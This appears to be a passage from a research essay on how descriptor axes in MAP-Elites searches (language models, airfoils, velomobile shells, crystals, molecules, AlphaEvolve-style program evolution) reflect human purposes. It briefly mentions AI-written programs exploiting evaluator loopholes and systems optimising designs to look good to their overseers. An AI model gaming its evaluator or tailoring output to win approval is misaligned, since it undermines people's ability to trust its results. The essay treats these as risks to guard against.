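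A 2026 successor, *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, applies minimal criteria to language models. Its system, AC/DC, evolves a population of models, partly by merging existing ones, alongside a population of tasks. One filter removes tasks that no model in the population can solve, which is the condition Brant and Stanley set for their mazes. The other removes models that produce gibberish because, the paper argues, they could otherwise dominate the population by matching correct answers with random strings of characters. The first filter would make sense for almost any purpose, but the second is there because people want readable text.

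## What descriptors decide when the search is for science or engineering

When a search is for a drug, a wing or an algorithm, someone has to use the result, so human purposes can influence the descriptors in more ways. In Mouret and Clune's example of a search for drug molecules, performance is how well the drug works, and the axes could be the molecule's size, production cost and perishability. Size is a physical feature, since anyone who counts the atoms gets the same number. Cost depends on factories, wages and ingredient prices, so the same molecule could land in a different cell ten years later. Perishability is partly physical, since chemistry determines how fast a molecule breaks down in warm, damp air, but it matters because people have to ship and store the drug.

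People can therefore affect the values on some axes, such as cost, but on others, such as size, they only decide whether to use the axis. The searches below use axes of the second kind.

### Wings and bicycle shells

Simulating the airflow around one design can take hours, which rules out the millions of trials that MAP-Elites normally needs. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2018), in *Data-Efficient Design Exploration through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination*, replace most simulations with the predictions of a Gaussian process. Like the damaged robot choosing gaits, the search ranks each design $x$ by its predicted performance $\mu(x)$ plus a bonus for the prediction's uncertainty $\sigma(x)$:

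$$\mathrm{UCB}(x)=\mu(x)+\kappa\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much uncertainty counts in a design's favor. If $\kappa$ is 1, a design with a prediction of 4.8 and an uncertainty of 0.5 beats one with 5.0 and 0.1, because it might turn out much better.

The first test concerned airfoils, the cross-sections of wings, which ten numbers described.

1. Simulate 50 airfoils spread evenly over the ten numbers, and fit the model to the results.
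2. Run MAP-Elites with the formula above as the performance measure. This needs no simulation.
3. Pick ten cells spread evenly over the grid and simulate the designs in them.
4. Refit the model and return to step 2, until the total reaches 1,000 simulations.
5. Run MAP-Elites once more on the plain predictions $\mu(x)$, and return that map.

The performance measure rewarded low drag and penalized airfoils that had too little lift or the wrong area compared with an existing high-performing airfoil. The axes were the height of the airfoil's highest point and that point's position along the wing, each divided into 25 intervals. Of the 625 cells, 577 were possible.

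With 1,000 simulations in total, the method found designs in every cell about as good as those the optimizer CMA-ES found with 1,000 simulations per cell. MAP-Elites did worse even with 100,000 simulations. When the researchers simulated the final designs, 90 percent of drag predictions were within 5 percent of the true value.

Both axes were also among the ten settings that the search varied. Gaier and colleagues chose them so that they could confine CMA-ES to one cell by limiting those two settings. The map is therefore not a guide to which features of a wing matter.

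The second test, which was closer to real design work, used the shells of velomobiles, which are enclosed, pedal-powered vehicles. Its axes were volume and curvature. Volume matters because a rider and the machinery have to fit inside, and curvature matters because it helps a thin shell keep its shape and reduces the effect of side winds. The program estimated curvature from nine lines across the surface, since measuring it exactly for millions of designs would have taken too long. Performance was the drag at 72 kilometers per hour.

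Gaier and colleagues ran this search with two ways of representing a shell, each using 16 numbers. One built the shell from curves, and the other stretched and squeezed a starting shape. In more than two-thirds of the cells, the two methods produced designs with drag within 5 percent of each other. But the map from the stretching method suggested that strong curvature makes large shells perform badly, while the map from the curve method showed no clear disadvantage. The stretching method could produce few shells that were both large and strongly curved, so the apparent relationship came from the limits of its search space. Neither axis of the map could have revealed this, so the second run was needed to find it.

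Volume is also a rough proxy for what a rider needs, since a shell with a large volume can still leave no space for the knees. The user is supposed to notice this while browsing the map, but will find a suitable shell only if one was the fastest for its volume and curvature.

*Full Domain Analysis in Fluid Dynamics* (2025) describes using features learned by a generative model as axes instead. A designer could not use such an axis to specify a shell that fits a tall rider.

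### Crystals and molecules

The same atoms can form crystals with very different properties, as carbon does in graphite and diamond. Researchers predicting crystal structures usually look for the most stable arrangement of atoms, but Wolinska, Walsh and Cully (2024), in *Illuminating the property space in crystal structure prediction using Quality-Diversity algorithms*, used MAP-Elites to find many arrangements.

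Their axes were the band gap, which indicates how well a material conducts electricity, and the shear modulus, which measures its resistance to being pushed out of shape. Performance was measured by energy per atom, where lower energy means a more stable crystal. Neural networks predicted all three quantities because accurate quantum-mechanical calculations would have been too slow. The archive had 200 Voronoi cells, and each run used about 5,000 evaluations. The table compares the results, averaged over ten runs, with known structures of up to 24 atoms in the repeating unit.

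| Material | Known structures | Cells they occupy | Known structures matched | Matched with high confidence | Runs that found the most stable structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide | 34 | 29 | 11 | 3 | 10 of 10 |
| Carbon | 44 | 26 | 15 | 6 | 7 of 10 |
| Silicon dioxide | 99 | 28 | 20 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
| Silicon carbide | 13 | 11 | 6 | 3 | Too large for the search |

(The article's text says that the search found 55 percent of the available structures for carbon and 77 percent for silicon dioxide, but the figures in its table work out to 58 and 71 percent of the occupied cells.)

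As the silicon dioxide row shows, this descriptor would make even a perfect search discard 71 of the 99 known structures, because the archive keeps only one per cell. Someone looking for a porous form to filter molecules would want an axis for pore size, and would probably find that the archive had kept the wrong structures.

A second problem is that a slightly distorted copy of a crystal can get a different predicted band gap and so its own cell. Wolinska and colleagues sorted one sample archive into 49 groups of similar structures, several of which took up more than one cell. In most of the cells where they expected a known structure, the search had stored one with a better predicted energy, so the known structure would have lost its place even if the search had found it. Some of these rivals may be real discoveries, but others probably score well only because of errors in the networks.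 Physical axes don't rule out such errors, because the program sorts structures by a model's estimates of their properties.

In *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity for Crystal Structure Prediction* (2024), Janmohamed, Wolinska and colleagues kept both axes and specified more of what people want by adding magnetism as a second performance measure. Each cell could hold up to ten crystals, none of which was worse than another in the cell on both stability and magnetism. For silicon dioxide, the new method matched a median of seven known structures, compared with one for a search that used stability alone. For silicon carbide, neither method matched any.

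Verhellen and Van den Abeele (2020), in *Illuminating elite patches of chemical space*, applied ideas from soft-robot design to the search for molecules. *Multi-Objective Evolutionary Design of Molecules with Enhanced Nonlinear Optical Properties* (2026) uses a MAP-Elites grid that sorts molecules by the number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen), from 5 to 30, and by the number of bonds between them, from 4 to 32.

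These axes are more closely related than they appear. A molecule with 20 heavy atoms needs at least 19 bonds to hold together, and each ring adds one, so a molecule with three rings has 22. The grid in effect sorts molecules by size and number of rings, and no molecule can fill the cells for 20 atoms and 10 bonds. The grid's ranges also exclude some molecules, such as one with 30 atoms and five rings, which has 34 bonds. The grid does not include cost and perishability, the other axes in Mouret and Clune's example.

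### Programs that language models write

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presents a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program. Another program scores each version, and a database stores the good ones for further rewriting. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the system's use on mathematical problems. *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard* (2025) gives the number of problems as 67 and reports that the system often matched the best known result and sometimes improved on it.

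AlphaEvolve's database draws on MAP-Elites and on the island model, in which several populations evolve separately and occasionally exchange programs. However, *ThetaEvolve* (2025) notes that the AlphaEvolve paper gives no further details, so outsiders don't know which axes the database uses. The best hint is in *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which mentions program length and code complexity as examples. AlphaEvolve's open versions and successors give more detail.

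| System | Axes of the grid |
|---|---|
| OpenEvolve, as *ThetaEvolve* describes it | For example, complexity and diversity |
| DeepEvolve (2025) | Performance, diversity and complexity, the last two based on code length and edit distance |
| RankEvolve (February 2026) | Code length, and edit distance from the other programs |
| AgenticEvolve (October 2026) | Whatever features the evaluator computes, such as program complexity |

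Developers set the descriptor axes in DeepEvolve (*Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, 2025) and *RankEvolve* (2026). In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), whoever writes the evaluator also sets the axes.

Edit distance counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If a programmer renames a variable from "x" to "total" in 20 places, the distance is about 100, although the program does exactly what it did before. Changing "<" to "<=" adds one character and can change every result. These axes sort programs by how they are written, so two different algorithms of similar length can compete for one cell while two versions of the same algorithm occupy separate cells. An axis for running time, or for which test cases a program fails, would come closer to describing behavior.

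That flaw matters less here than it would for crystals, because the user typically wants one good program, not the collection. The grid is there to keep the search from getting stuck. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) explains that OpenEvolve uses its grid to pick extra example programs for the language model, and uses another rule to choose which program to rewrite. The grid can still affect the result. In tests reported by *CodeEvolve* (2025), another open system, MAP-Elites was necessary to beat AlphaEvolve's results, and the Voronoi version did best. Those tests compared kinds of grid and didn't show whether the axes were good.

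People specify far more through the evaluator, which the user typically writes, than through the descriptors. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), in which mathematicians used AlphaEvolve, warns that "correctness is inseparable from the specification of the scoring function." The paper explains that the meaning of a discovered function depends on the test cases, the function's inputs, the penalties and tie-breakers, and the stopping rule.

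In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led the system to valid solutions. A user may also discover too late that the evaluator has a loophole. The pipeline in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) therefore includes a second AI agent to reject programs that exploit the evaluator.

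### Sorting the axes

| Axis | What determines its value | Why someone would use it |
|---|---|---|
| A drug's size | The molecule | To learn how size affects the drug |
| A drug's cost | Factories, wages and prices | People have to make the drug |
| A drug's perishability | Chemistry and storage conditions | People have to store it |
| An airfoil's highest point | Geometry | To compare search algorithms |
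| A shell's volume | Geometry | The rider has to fit |
| A shell's curvature | Geometry, estimated from nine lines | Strength and side winds |
| A crystal's band gap and shear modulus | Physics, estimated by neural networks | Electronic and mechanical uses |
| A molecule's atoms and bonds | The molecule | To keep molecules of different structure |
| A program's length | The text of the program | To keep the search from getting stuck |
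| A program's edit distance | Its text and the other programs found so far | To keep the search from getting stuck |

Only cost and perishability have values that depend on people, and both come from Mouret and Clune's hypothetical example. One likely reason is that ease of computation has influenced these archives as much as what people wanted to know. A program can quickly calculate a shell's volume, but estimating a drug's production cost takes a model of the chemical industry.

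### Could a research system do without human purposes?

Safety researchers have a separate reason to care how much of a search depends on people. In the 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Scott Garrabrant and Ramana Kumar urge more work on advanced AI that contains no "human models", meaning models of what people prefer or approve of, or of how they think. Their example is an AI system that designs a city's transit network. People's approval of the design is more independent evidence that it is sound if the system has no model of what they approve of, because a system with such a model may have optimized the design to look good to them. Garrabrant and Kumar concede that human models are useful and hard to avoid.

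The crystal search comes close to what they have in mind. It models energy, conductivity and stiffness but not what people want, and it still found the most stable form of titanium dioxide in every run without anyone describing that form. Stability matters for almost any use of a material, so using it to measure performance specifies little about particular purposes. A research system could therefore find true and even useful things without a model of human purposes.

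It is harder to decide which of the other crystals to keep. If a program drew the axes at random from a long list of physical properties, the archive would still hold stable, varied crystals, and some would be useful by luck. People would bring in their purposes later, when they chose which of the stored crystals to make.

AlphaEvolve is a less clear case. Its language models learned from human writing, and the user describes the problem to them in words so that they understand what the user intends. An evaluator written as ordinary code checks the results without relying on that understanding. The check becomes less independent when a language model's evaluation counts toward the score, as it does alongside test results in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*. A second agent that looks for cheating raises a related difficulty, because it has to judge what the evaluator's author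 meant.

One can see the descriptor, then, as a limit on such a system's independence. A system could escape this limit by writing its own descriptors, as language models already do for robots, but those descriptors still reflect human ideas of what matters.

People can also use the descriptor to direct the system. In a 2020 paper on safe open-ended AI, Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity, and ask whether people can productively and predictably control the creativity of systems that keep inventing. A readable descriptor eases this tension somewhat, because people can inspect it and set it before the run without specifying the solutions. For example, someone who wants shells for tall riders can add an axis for headroom without knowing what such a shell looks like.

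A descriptor is a poor way to forbid anything. Suppose a drug company worries about toxicity and makes it an axis with four levels. MAP-Elites will then look for the most effective molecule at every level, including the most toxic level. Without that axis, the search would not specifically look for highly toxic molecules. A prohibition belongs in a penalty or a filter, such as the penalty for airfoils with too little lift. Even then, the program must evaluate a candidate before rejecting it, which is harmless in a simulation but may not be in a laboratory.

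Both views are right, and how much each matters depends on the search. In searches for shells and crystals, the descriptor strongly and fairly visibly controls what people get to choose from. In searches for programs, it reflects almost nothing about human purposes, and anyone who wants to direct or audit the search should look at the evaluator first.

### What a report should disclose

A reader can check a single result without most of this information. For example, anyone can verify that circles fit in a rectangle without knowing how a database sorted the programs that placed them. But a claim that a search explored widely, found "all the different kinds" of something, or worked without human goals needs more support.

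- **The axes.** Give the code and units, and say whether a measurement, a formula or a trained model supplies each value. If it is a model, name its training data and its typical error.
- **The cells.** Give the ranges, the number of cells and how many of them can be filled. Where known solutions exist, say how many share a cell, as Wolinska and colleagues did for silicon dioxide.
- **The reason for the axes.** Say who chose them and which alternatives they tried. Gaier and colleagues explain that they picked the airfoil axes to make a comparison possible, and readers of the map need to know that.
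- **The evaluator.** Publish the tests, penalties, tie-breakers and stopping rule, along with any filter against cheating and examples of what it rejected.
- **The search space.** Say what it can't express, and if possible repeat the run with another encoding, as in the test with two kinds of shell.
- **The archive's use.** Say whether it is the product, a source of parents, or a source of examples for a language model.
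- **The discarded solutions.** Keep them with their raw measurements. *AgenticEvolve* stores every program its agents submit, including failed ones, so someone with a different purpose could sort them again along other axes. This recovers solutions that the search found and dropped, but not those that a search with other axes would have found.
- **A second descriptor.** Report how the results changed in a second search with axes that someone else chose. Where that is too expensive, placing the saved solutions on the other axes is a cheaper first check.
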